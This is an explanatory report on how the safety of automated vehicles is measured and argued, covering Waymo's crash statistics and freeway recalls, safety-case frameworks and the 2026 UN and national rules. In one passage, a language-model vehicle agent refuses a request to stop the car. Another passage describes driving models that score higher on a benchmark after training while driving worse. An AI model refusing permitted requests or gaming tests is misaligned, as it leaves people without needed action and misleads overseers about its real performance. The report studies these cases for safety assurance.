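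That is also the weakest part of the proposal for cars. A nuclear plant has a well-understood safe state, but emergency braking addresses only some road hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby cite American Automobile Association tests in which current automatic braking was somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but ineffective against side collisions at intersections. They also mention the opposing view that the variety of hazards matters less at the last second, when the only useful responses are to brake or swerve. The emergency system would still have to choose correctly between the two.

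As an improvement, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a set of emergency systems, each for a narrow range of conditions. Radar with hard braking might suit slow traffic, while on a highway, longer-range cameras could trigger a reduction in speed. Another assured component would have to recognise the conditions and select the right system. They think this task is fairly simple, but the accident in Abbaspour and colleagues' worked example began when software mistook an ordinary road for the motorway beside it.

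## Evidence from the road, software updates and repairs

A driving system's record on public roads can include failures that nobody thought to simulate, verify or check for. But the worst outcomes are rare, so measuring how often they happen takes an enormous amount of driving. Developers also keep changing the software, so the record of an earlier version may not apply to the current one.

### How many miles a claim needs

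Suppose a system has fatal crashes at a constant average rate of λ per mile. The chance that it drives n miles without one is e^(−λn). After a record with no deaths, engineers can rule out any rate that would have had less than a 5% chance of producing that record. Setting e^(−λn) equal to 0.05 gives the number of miles they need:

n = −ln(0.05)/λ ≈ 3/λ

For a rate of one death per 100 million miles, close to the US average, n is about 300 million miles. One death during those miles would raise the requirement to about 470 million miles, and two would raise it to about 630 million.

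Those miles would show only that the system is probably no worse than the chosen rate. Showing that it is better than human drivers can take much longer. If its true death rate is 20% lower, then over 300 million miles it would have an average of 2.4 deaths to the humans' 3, and chance could easily hide the difference. To have an 80% chance of demonstrating an improvement with 95% confidence, engineers need roughly:

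n ≈ (1.645 + 0.84√r)² / (λ(1 − r)²)

Here λ is the human rate and r is the system's true rate divided by the human rate. The last column below applies the formula to injury crashes, using the human rate from Waymo's comparison, 3.77 per million miles.

| True improvement over human drivers | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for injury crashes |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.6 billion | 1.7 million |
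| 50% | 2 billion | 5 million |
| 20% | 14 billion | 38 million |

Waymo drives more than 4 million miles a week. At that pace, driving 14 billion miles would take almost 70 years. Developers therefore rely mainly on data from less severe crashes, which happen often enough to count.

### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below are calculated from its published percentages and differences. The intervals are calculated with the statistical method Waymo uses for its crash rates, assuming the human figures are exact.

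| Crash outcome | Waymo | Expected for human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

An earlier peer-reviewed paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, covered 56.7 million miles. It found significantly fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, and no significant increase in any of 11 crash types. The reduction in airbag crashes between vehicles at intersections had a 95% interval of 76% to 98%.

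The benefit varies widely by crash type. In the June data, Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, while human drivers would have had 404. It had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with 169 for human drivers. These totals include crashes regardless of fault, so they do not show how often another driver ran into the back of a Waymo.

Waymo combines deaths with serious injuries, so deaths do not have their own row. Combining them gives a usable sample, but a crash that breaks someone's leg counts the same as one that kills. Even if nobody had died in 271.3 million miles, that would rule out only death rates above about 1.1 per 100 million miles.

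Small samples also make some of the city figures look stronger than they are. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes in Atlanta. It estimated that a typical driver would have had about 1.2 such crashes over the 5.4 million miles it had driven there. At that rate, a human driver would have had about a 30% chance of having none (e^−1.2). Waymo also had none in Los Angeles, but the human benchmark implies about ten there, so luck is a very unlikely explanation.

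### The human benchmark

A fair comparison needs human crash data from similar driving. Waymo's benchmark uses police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the areas where the company operates, excluding freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

Waymo assumes that 32% of human drivers' injury crashes are not reported to the police and raises the human benchmark to compensate. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo makes no such correction for airbag or serious-injury crashes, which probably understates its reductions in those crashes.

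Other uncertainties are harder to quantify. Crash rates are higher late at night, but Waymo says the available mileage data do not separate human driving by time of day. Waymo also needs police reports to classify its own serious crashes, and marks a case "unknown" if it cannot get the report in time. With only three serious crashes on record, two more would lower the reduction from 95% to 91%.

The benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers and old cars. It is the right comparison for estimating Waymo's effect on current crashes, but it does not show how Waymo compares with a sober, attentive driver in a modern car. Reliable crash and mileage totals for such drivers are hard to get.

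These problems are unlikely to explain the whole difference, because the benchmark would have to be about 19 times too high for Waymo's serious-crash rate to match the human rate.

### Koopman's objection to relying on testing

In a June conference talk, Philip Koopman called the idea that testing produces safety a "big misunderstanding" (James, 2026, *Testing alone is not enough to improve embodied AI safety*). He wants developers to understand functional safety, cybersecurity, machine learning and how people interact with computers, and says many AI specialists do not know what safety assurance involves.

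The case for fleet statistics is that they measure the results of a developer's safety work, whatever method the developer used. They include crashes that nobody predicted, whereas a hazard analysis can look thorough and still omit an important hazard. Waymo's record is now large enough to show a substantial safety benefit on city streets.

But developers can collect crash statistics only by exposing the public to the system. These statistics also average over past roads and conditions, which can hide a dangerous response to a rare situation, and they miss dangerous behaviour that doesn't cause a crash. Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones* describes 13 cases in April and May 2026 in which Waymo cars entered freeway construction zones. None caused a collision or injury, so Waymo's crash rates don't count them.

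Waymo accepts part of this argument. It describes its crash data as "retrospective validation" and says it uses a safety case to decide whether its system is ready. The statistics are good evidence that Waymo's cars have reduced crashes on surface streets, but much weaker evidence about a new road type or a specific repair.

### Supervised and driverless Teslas

Mileage is harder to interpret when a person is supervising. Suppose a system would crash once every 100,000 miles on its own, and drivers prevent 99% of those crashes. With supervision, it would crash once every 10 million miles. If the developer removed the driver, crashes would become 100 times as frequent with no change to the software.

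Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a Level 2 driver-assistance system despite its name. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility involving cars using FSD, one of which killed a pedestrian. It opened another in October 2025 into reports that cars using FSD had run red lights and driven into opposing lanes. Both investigations concern cars with a supervising driver, not Tesla's robotaxis.

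*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, November 2026) reports further cases from NHTSA filings. Autopilot is Tesla's older and simpler driver-assistance system, so that description does not establish that all three crashes involved FSD. A system can also be engaged during a crash it did not cause. Hill and Parkinson question how much the public can learn from such heavily redacted records.

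The investigations and the three crashes do not establish a crash rate, which would require the number of miles driven with each system on comparable roads. Evidence about driverless Teslas has to come from driverless miles, or from supervised drives in which Tesla also counts the crashes the supervisor prevented.

### Which miles count after an update

When a developer changes a model's weights, the miles driven before the change are evidence about a different system. The strictest response is to restart the mileage count from zero. Even with Waymo's fleet, another 300 million miles would take about 75 weeks, and any update during that time would restart the count. The opposite extreme is to count all the old miles in full, which assumes that the update made nothing worse. That assumption needs evidence, because retraining can damage behaviour that previously worked.

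For common outcomes, recent miles alone may be enough. Between the March and June 2026 editions of its data, Waymo added 50.7 million miles, and its total of serious crashes stayed at three. At the June benchmark rate, human drivers would have had about 11 serious crashes over that distance. Having none puts Waymo's rate below about 28% of the human rate, with 95% confidence. Some police reports may have been missing, and Waymo changed its software during the quarter, but the improvement over human drivers does not depend on miles from years ago.

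Statisticians can also give old miles partial credit. If neither the old nor the new software has had a certain kind of crash, and engineers begin with no preference among possible rates, the 95% upper limit on the new rate is:

λ ≤ 3 / (w·n_old + n_new)

The weight w runs from 0, which discards the old miles, to 1, which counts them in full. With 200 million old miles, 20 million new ones and w = 0.5, the limit is 3/120 million, or 2.5 crashes per 100 million miles. With w = 0, the limit is 15 per 100 million miles, six times as high. The formula gives no basis for choosing w.

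Regression tests can help to justify a software update. Engineers rerun recorded and simulated scenes with the old and new software and look for any that the new software handles worse. If it handles none of 30,000 randomly chosen scenes worse, they can be 95% confident that it does worse in fewer than one in 10,000 scenes of that kind. These tests are useful for finding common regressions, but they cannot rule out a new fault that appears once in 100 million miles, and their results can be wrong where the simulator is unrealistic.

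In a staged release, a developer installs the update on a few cars first and watches for problems. Suppose the old software had one fatal crash per 100 million miles, and engineers think there is a 1% chance that an update has made such crashes 100 times as frequent. That small chance roughly doubles the expected rate:

(0.99 × 1) + (0.01 × 100) = 1.99 per 100 million miles

If the first cars drive 1 million miles without a fatal crash, the chance that the update is this bad falls to about 0.4%, and the expected rate falls to 1.4. After 5 million miles without one, the expected rate is back to almost exactly 1. A staged release can therefore rule out a disastrous update fairly quickly, but it can't detect one that doubles the death rate, because the chance of driving 5 million miles without a fatal crash would fall only from 95% to 90%.

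Counting miles also works poorly for a fault that appears only in one uncommon situation. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) concerns Waymo cars that stopped for a school bus but set off again while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. Waymo released the repair in stages from 5 to 17 November 2025. A year later, NHTSA was examining whether the repair had worked. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), most of the violations under review happened after Waymo said it had deployed the repair. To judge such a repair, engineers need to count the cars' encounters with stopped school buses.

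### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's attempts to keep its cars out of closed freeway lanes show how hard it can be to establish that a repair is sufficient. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) contains Waymo's account of the first repair. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) and *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) describe the filing for the second recall, 26E086.

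| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six incidents in Phoenix, cars drive past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones |
| From 20 April | Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has improved how its operation identifies and responds to closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the Bay Area drive between cones into closed lanes |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
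| 16 June | Waymo begins updating the software |
| 17 June | Waymo files recall 26E035, covering 3,871 vehicles |
| 25 June | Waymo begins to resume freeway service |
| 29 June | All the driverless vehicles have the update |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more closed-lane incidents |
| 6 November | Waymo releases an update to reduce exposure to closed lanes |
| 9 November | Three cars enter lanes closed off with cones |
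| 11 November | California bars Waymo from its freeways |
| 19 November | Waymo files recall 26E086, covering 4,488 vehicles |

According to the first recall, the cars may have behaved this way because they failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The June update was meant to improve recognition of construction zones, change the priorities and slow the car when it detected that it might be in one. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and let its remote staff do more to help a car that entered one.

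Waymo left the field for the cause of the defect blank in both the report it filed with NHTSA on 17 June and the amended version of 2 July. It does not attribute the fault to a learned component anywhere in either version. A neural network could cause a failure to recognise a construction zone, but so could a sensor, a map or a hand-written rule. In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, Koopman asks whether Waymo's move to end-to-end learning has made its faults harder to repair, but does not claim that it has.

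Koopman mainly criticizes Waymo's repair process. The measures that followed the April incidents did not prevent the May incidents, in which cars passed between cones in another state. Waymo had also kept operating after quick fixes for school buses and flooded roads, and further incidents followed in both cases. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the flooding defect meant that a car might slow down for a flooded lane on a faster road but not stop. Koopman argues that restrictions based on tracking every hazard are hard to make work because unexpected situations keep arising.

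In June, Koopman asked why anyone should believe that the next quick fix would work. The incidents in October and November make that a fair question, although Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from them.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles restricted Waymo's freeway operations after two incidents in the Bay Area. Three Waymos entered an active closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and another tried to pass police who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Motor1's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (2026) dates the Burlingame incident to 5 November. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* places it in the following week, which fits better with the recall filing, which dates three such entries to 9 November. If KQED is right, the Burlingame incident happened after the latest update.

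The department called the freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety". *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips in every market. Removing freeway trips is also the interim remedy under the second recall, because Waymo was still working on a permanent one in late November.

On the same day, Waymo filed another recall, this one over intersections where a person directs traffic. Claims Journal describes a collision in which a Waymo vehicle had followed an officer's directions, but then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had finished updating the software to address this problem on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

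### Evidence that would have supported the repair

The cars returned to freeways nine days after Waymo began the June update. Waymo may have tested the update thoroughly before then, but the filing describes only what the repair changed and gives no test results. A convincing test would have started with the 13 spring incidents. Engineers could replay each one in simulation, first with the old software to confirm that the simulation reproduces the failure, and then with the new software. They could also vary the cone spacing, lighting, signs and surrounding traffic, because a repair fitted to the details of the original scenes might fail in others.

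They would also need to test the two suspected faults separately, because changing a car's priorities will not help if it misses the cones, and better recognition will not help if it sees them but drives between them to avoid something else. The change in priorities should also be tested for side effects, since a car that tries harder to stay out of closed lanes might respond worse to a stopped vehicle or debris in an open lane.

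Road tests would then have to cover enough closures. By the earlier formula, 3,000 encounters in which the car never entered a closed lane would show with 95% confidence that it enters fewer than one in 1,000. Whether that is good enough depends on the size of the fleet. If Waymo's cars encountered 500 freeway closures a day, the 11 incidents between 1 October and 9 November would amount to about one in 1,800 encounters. Software with that failure rate would have a 19% chance of getting through 3,000 encounters without entering a closed lane, and a 58% chance of getting through 1,000.

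Waymo would need about 45,000 encounters without an entry to support a claim of no more than one entry a month across such a fleet. The whole fleet would take three months to collect them, so simulation or closed-course testing would have to provide much of the evidence.

Even those numbers hold only if the encounters are independent, and the incidents suggest they are not. All 13 spring incidents happened on three days, seven of them on 18 May. Cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same confusing set of cones. A thousand trips past one closure are therefore closer to one test than to a thousand, so engineers should count different closures as well as trips.

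The incidents in the second recall begin on 1 October, 14 weeks after Waymo started returning to freeways. At the rate of the weeks that followed, about 27 incidents would have occurred in those 14 weeks. If there really were none, chance is not a plausible explanation and something must have changed, possibly the software, the amount of freeway driving, the roadworks or the vehicles. The first recall covered only Waymo's fifth-generation system, while the second also covers the sixth. Safety evidence that was sound in June might therefore not have applied to the fleet in October.

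A staged return to freeways could have limited the consequences. Waymo could have started with a few cars, recorded every closure they approached and agreed in advance to stop expanding if any car entered one. Motor1 reports that Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, which lets it collect data on such encounters while someone can intervene. Before lifting the ban, the department wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. It has not said publicly how many encounters it would require or what failure rate it would accept.

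## Safety cases and approval rules

Waymo has to persuade a regulator that its evidence is good enough before its cars can return to California's freeways. A safety case sets out this kind of argument in full, and regulators are starting to base approval of automated vehicles on it. Its strength depends on how thoroughly people have looked for places where it could be wrong.

### A short safety case for an end-to-end model

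Suppose a company wants to run driverless cars on city streets with limits up to 50 km/h, day and night, without snow. An end-to-end model drives, and a separate checker can stop the car. The top claim is that the cars are acceptably safe in those conditions. Five sub-claims might support it:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers have identified the important hazards | Hazard analysis, search for triggering conditions | Nobody listed a person carrying a mattress |
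| The model fails to stop in at most one in 10,000 encounters with a pedestrian behind a van | 30,000 simulated encounters without a failure | Simulated pedestrians are easier to see than real ones |
| The checker misses at most 1% of the model's dangerous failures | 300 simulated failures, all caught | Glare blinds the model and the checker together |
| Updates do not make the car less safe | Regression tests, staged release | Retraining changed behaviour that nobody retested |
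| The company finds and repairs problems in service | Fleet data, incident reports | The data leave out dangerous behaviour that causes no crash |

The last column lists defeaters, which are reasons the argument might be wrong. For example, even if the car stopped in all 30,000 simulated encounters, it may stop less reliably on a real street.

The company can refute a defeater with new evidence, narrow the claim, or openly accept the doubt as a remaining risk. To refute the defeater about simulated pedestrians, engineers might stage 300 encounters on a closed course with moving dummies. If the car stops every time, they can be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than one in 100 encounters, but that limit is 100 times the claimed rate. To support the claimed rate, they would also need evidence that the simulator and the track agree closely, including on near misses.

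Doubts about the sub-claims also add up. If each of the five has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is about 23% when they are independent and could be as high as 25% otherwise.

### Assurance 2.0

Bloomfield and Rushby, who proposed the layered checkers described earlier, also developed Assurance 2.0, a method that makes defeaters a formal part of the safety case. According to Chen and colleagues, it encourages developers to look for reasons to doubt a claim and eliminate them, rather than only collect evidence for it. The goal is "indefeasible" confidence, which means that no credible new information would overturn the judgement. This is very hard to reach on public roads, where new kinds of hazard keep appearing.

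The method allows five types of step in an argument:

- Concretion makes a vague claim specific, as when "acceptably safe" becomes a limit of one failure in 10,000 encounters.
- Substitution replaces one claim with another, such as a claim about real streets with one about simulated streets.
- Decomposition divides a claim into smaller ones, as in the table.
- Calculation derives a number, such as the failure rate that 30,000 passes support.
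- Evidence incorporation connects a claim to the test log or report behind it.

A "side claim" justifies a step in the argument. Substituting simulated streets for real ones requires the side claim that the simulator is realistic enough, and the defeater about pedestrians is a reason to doubt that claim. Writing the side claim down makes it harder for a reviewer to overlook the assumption.

### UL 4600, AMLAS and ISO/TS 5083

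Several published documents help developers decide what belongs in a safety case. UL 4600, a US standard first published in 2020, covers autonomous products that operate without human supervision. Philip Koopman led its drafting. The standard requires a safety case and lists subjects the case must address, including machine learning, maintenance and the behaviour of people near the vehicle, but it sets no pass mark for driving. Developers must also define safety performance indicators, measurements that show whether a claim still holds in service. The company in the example could count how often its cars pass within a metre of a pedestrian, and reopen the case if the count exceeds a limit.

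Indicators based on near misses give earlier warning than crashes, but they are imperfect. A European Commission paper, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, tested two indicators on a dataset with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Given one random crash and one random stretch of normal driving, the distance to the vehicle ahead would rank the crash as riskier about 88% of the time (a score of 0.883), compared with 50% for random guessing. The time to a possible collision would do so about 83% of the time (0.832).

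AMLAS, guidance from the University of York, covers the learned component. It takes developers through six stages, each with a template argument: defining the scope, setting safety requirements for the component, managing data, training, verification and deployment. Chen and colleagues note that the evidence is difficult and expensive to produce, that most of the work is manual, and that AMLAS does not fully address systems that keep learning in operation. AMLAS is also harder to apply to an end-to-end model, because it starts from a safety requirement that engineers have already assigned to the component, such as detecting a pedestrian at 24 metres. When the component does nearly all the driving, its requirement is almost as broad as the safety case's top claim.

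ISO/TS 5083, a 2025 technical specification for Level 3 and 4 vehicles, combines the methods of ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 in one framework for the whole driving system. It also covers the period after release, when developers monitor the fleet, investigate incidents and manage changes. As Chen and colleagues read it, a company that retrains its model would assess the effects, repeat the relevant tests and update the safety case.

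### The Warwick and Wayve framework

Chen and colleagues, most of them at the University of Warwick and one at Wayve, divide the safety case for an end-to-end system into three phases to make sure that it leaves nothing out. The phases are setting requirements (five stages), verification and validation (six stages), and the period after deployment (four stages). Test planning and incident handling are two of these stages.

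They then divide each of the 15 stages using six factors adapted from manufacturing. Five are people, tools, methods, materials (including datasets and test results) and the working environment. The sixth, measurement, evaluates each of the other five. Each stage therefore has ten parts, and the full case has at least 150, not counting defeaters.

The case study applies three parts of this framework to Wayve's driving system. In one, the claim is that suitable people plan the tests. The evidence is the CVs of the test manager, project manager and quality lead, and reports confirming that each is qualified and experienced. In another, the claim is that the methods for monitoring deployed cars are appropriate, and the evidence is a description of each method and an audit report.

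These template entries show that engineers can fit an end-to-end project into the framework, which would help a reviewer notice if nobody had checked the test staff's qualifications. The study contains no collision rates, test outcomes or worked defeaters, so it provides no evidence that Wayve's cars are safe. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their qualitative criteria are not enough to judge complex evidence.

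The framework also leaves the hardest problem near the top of the argument. Its first step replaces "the vehicle is acceptably safe" with "the vehicle meets all its requirements", supported by a side claim that the requirements are complete and correct. An end-to-end model learns from recordings because nobody can write down everything a good driver does, so this side claim is very hard to establish for it. The framework places model training under requirements instead of giving it a separate phase, although training produces most of the behaviour.

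### Zoox's total risk estimate

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, published a safety case framework in August 2026. Its top-level measure is an estimate of how many miles Zoox vehicles will drive per collision, per injury and per death. The estimate covers the driving software, the vehicle hardware and the company's operations, including mistakes by remote staff who advise the cars.

To combine these sources, engineers have to add collision rates, not the distances between collisions. Suppose driving software causes one collision every 2 million miles, hardware causes one every 10 million and operations cause one every 20 million. The rates per million miles are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05, which add up to 0.65, or about one collision every 1.5 million miles.

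Zoox searches simulated scenarios for likely collisions, then weights the results by how often its fleet encounters such conditions. It also replays recorded drives through the latest software, stages difficult scenes on closed courses and tests new software in cars with human supervisors. Before any safety-relevant change to the software, hardware or operations, the combined estimate must meet a target based on human crash data for similar roads. Because an average can hide rare emergencies, Zoox also requires the software to do at least as well as ordinary human drivers in a separate set of simulated emergencies.

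Chen and colleagues' framework helps a reviewer find missing work, while Zoox's leads to a decision on whether to release a particular version. Zoox's software has separate functions for perception, prediction and planning, plus a collision checker with its own perception, so it has more parts to analyse than a single network.

Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* quotes the company's Qi Hommes as saying that 3 million miles of real driving give "quite a high confidence" in the predictions. That distance can support more confidence about injuries than about deaths. At the human rate in Waymo's benchmark, 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, human drivers would have about 11 such crashes over 3 million miles, which is enough to test a prediction about injuries. At one death per 100 million miles, the expected number of deaths is 0.03, so the prediction for deaths rests almost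 entirely on the analysis. Zoox's description of the framework gives no numerical targets or results, and Axios notes that the framework is the company's own method, not an independent certification.

### Models that the carmaker did not build

Zoox designs its own vehicle and software and runs its own fleet. By contrast, a carmaker that buys a general-purpose language model for a vehicle agent has to assure the safety of a model that another company trained for other purposes. Feakins and colleagues call the developer's work "upstream" and the carmaker's "downstream". For earlier learned components, a carmaker could require suitable data, training and records from the start. With a commercial language model, it usually controls none of these and cannot inspect the model's internals.

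Further training by the carmaker is not enough to solve the problem. Feakins and colleagues cite research from 2023 in which training a model on apparently harmless data changed its behaviour in unintended ways. Instructions in the prompt are also weak protection, because the carmaker depends on the model to follow them.

Their proposed safety argument divides the carmaker's work on alignment into choosing a model, evaluating it and adding safeguards around it. Better arrangements with the developer could strengthen each part:

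| Source of evidence | What it could supply | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | A fixed model version, notice of changes, reports of known failures, support for the life of the car | Evidence that the fixed version is safe |
| Evaluations | Refusal rates, delays and errors on driving requests | Behaviour on requests that nobody tested |
| Access | Training records, weights, internal activity, perhaps through an independent assessor | A reliable way to read safety from them |

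A fixed version of the model matters most, because without one the developer could change the model and make the carmaker's tests out of date. A fixed version can be tested fairly quickly. When Feakins and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to stop the car, it refused. To show that a model refuses fewer than one in 10,000 requests to stop, a carmaker would need about 30,000 trials without a refusal, which would take about 26 hours at the 3.09 seconds that GPT-5.2 averaged in the same set-up. The result would apply only to the kinds of phrasing and situations tested.

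The EU's AI Act requires most developers of general-purpose models to give companies that build on them documentation about the models' capabilities and limitations. But this is far less than the training data and test records that a carmaker would expect for a component built to order.

The same split can arise when a company such as Wayve or NVIDIA supplies the driving model. In October 2026, Britain presented a UN working group with a paper on approving a driving system separately from the vehicle, as authorities already do with tyres and lamps. The supplier could then go through one assessment instead of one for every car model. But GlobalAutoRegs' summary lists several difficulties, including requirements that are hard to divide, suppliers that may withhold information and unclear legal responsibility. The braking distance in the pedestrian example depends on both the supplier's model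 and the carmaker's brakes, so somebody would still have to test them together.

### The UN rules adopted in June 2026

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted two sets of rules for automated driving. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority approves a vehicle type before sale. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a separate agreement, whose members include the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Both require a system to be free of unreasonable risk and to drive at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver", a standard that Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026) reports from the draft.

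Japan's representative told the forum in March that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict tests with pass marks, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). The law firm Sidley makes a similar point in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The main duties fit together as follows:

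- The manufacturer runs an audited safety management system, which covers how it finds and controls risks throughout the life of the driving system.
- It submits a safety case showing that the system can perform the whole driving task safely.
- It tests in simulation, on tracks and on roads, and shows that its test methods, including its simulators, are credible.
- It monitors the cars in service and reports safety problems. Each car must carry a recorder for safety-relevant data.

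Under the credibility rule, the company in the example would have to answer the defeater about simulated pedestrians before approval. Draft guidance also describes how assessors can choose their own confirmatory tests. GlobalAutoRegs reports that these can take place inside, at the edge of or outside the operational design domain. Twenty such tests can't reliably detect a low failure rate, because a car that fails one test in 100 has an 82% chance of passing them all. But if a safety case claims near-perfect performance and the car actually fails one test in ten, there is an 88% chance that it will fail at least one of the twenty.

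The text still has gaps. A British paper from September found that some requirements have no matching assessment method, and vice versa. The reporting rules may also be hard to apply consistently. In May, SAE proposed guidance under which a performance problem counts as an unreasonable risk only if its frequency and severity justify that conclusion. Waymo's entries into closed freeway lanes, which injured nobody, would be hard to classify under that guidance.

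The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of Regulation 185 on 30 July 2026, and they have six months to object. Unless more than a fifth do, the regulation will enter into force around 30 January 2027, except in countries that have objected or opted out. This is later than the estimate of about a month in UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*. The global technical regulation has no single start date for drivers or manufacturers, because each country decides how to bring it into national law.

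### End-to-end models and software updates

The UN drafters left end-to-end AI for a second phase of work, so for now an authority would judge such a model under the same general requirements as any other driving system. In October, Japan proposed identifying the problems specific to end-to-end models, discussing whether the models need their own requirements, and only then amending the rules. Its paper mentions limited visibility into decisions and the difficulty of reproducing results and finding the cause of an accident.

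The last problem could arise before approval. Under the draft guidance, a manufacturer whose system is involved in a collision during testing must analyse the root cause and, if the system contributed, show how it has dealt with the causes. With an end-to-end model, engineers may be able to show only that a retrained version no longer fails in that scene and similar ones.

The rules for updates build on UN Regulation No. 156, which covers software updates in general. A UN paper on AI in vehicles, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, treats a retrained model as a new version of the system. The manufacturer must validate and verify it again, have it reassessed and release it through a controlled update. Regulated safety systems do not learn continuously on the road.

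That leaves open how large a change must be before an authority has to approve the system again. The second phase includes work on these thresholds. The Netherlands has proposed auditing how a company manages its data, training and changes, partly to avoid a new approval for every model update. This would suit developers that retrain often. However, a good process can still produce a bad version, so the audit would also need evidence from each update. The European Commission has separately proposed an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Final drafts from the second phase are due by January 2029.

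### China, the United States and the European Union

China's mandatory standard GB 44721:2026, published on 30 July, applies to new types of Level 3 and 4 vehicles from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later. China Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026) reports that manufacturers must assure safety throughout the product's life and carry out simulation, field and road tests. The standard does not cover automated parking.

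In GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026), China's representative described China's national rules as based on the UN draft, with more detailed provisions. For example, if the user of a Level 3 car fails to take over, the car must be able to change lanes, try to stop at the roadside without blocking traffic, and turn on its hazard lights. It may stop in its lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. An inspector can check much of this directly, whether the software is hand-written or learned.

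The United States helped write the global regulation but does not have to adopt all of it. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that a country that supports the agreement is expected to start its national process for incorporating the regulation, but can give written notice if it decides not to. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases, safety management and construction zones. The public can comment until at least 31 July 2027. With no federal performance standard for automated driving, developers largely decide when their cars are ready. NHTSA can still investigate defects and oversee recalls, and states such as California can restrict operations.

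EU type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles require manufacturers to run a safety management system and document that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk during its lifetime. The AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI, as adopted in 2024, do not apply directly to products covered by the vehicle-approval laws. A driving model therefore needs vehicle approval but not a separate high-risk assessment under the Act. However, the European Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes further vehicle rules about AI safety components.

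| Rules | Main basis for judging safety | Status |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Safety management, safety case, tests, monitoring | Expected in force around 30 January 2027 |
| Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | Largely the same | Each country decides what to adopt |
| China, GB 44721:2026 | Life-cycle assurance and tests, with more detailed provisions | New types from July 2027, all types from July 2028 |
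| United States, federal | Developer's judgement, voluntary guidance, defect investigations | Guidance under revision |
| European Union | Type approval, documentation, safety management | In force for fully automated vehicles |

### Rationalised decisions and tests that developers can train for

A company that has already chosen a launch date has a strong incentive to write a safety case that supports it. Chen and colleagues, drawing on work by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, note that developers sometimes use safety cases to document decisions they have already made. The developer also chooses the claims, much of the evidence and often the defeaters. A weak argument could be harder to notice in a case with 150 well-organised parts.

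Fixed tests leave much less room for this kind of argument, because a car either stops for the dummy or hits it. But developers can easily train a learned model for a published test. A company could add thousands of simulated versions of the official braking test to its training data, and the model might learn to stop for that dummy in that setting without becoming safer around people. This can happen even if the company doesn't intend to cheat. When Zhu and colleagues compared driving models before and after reinforcement learning, two scored higher on a benchmark afterward but were worse at keeping to their lanes.

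The UN approach of combining a safety case with tests chosen by an assessor is better than either method alone. The safety case can cover hazards that nobody has written a test for, and unannounced tests make it riskier for a developer to exaggerate. Fixed tests are still useful as a minimum for behaviour that is easy to specify, such as turning on the hazard lights after an emergency stop.

The arrangement works only if the evidence can change the decision. Developers could set their release criteria before they see the results, pay outside reviewers to write defeaters, and publish how often safety reviews have blocked a release and why. Zoox's clearance process is meant to stop any version that misses its targets, but the company's published account of the process includes no record of a version that failed.
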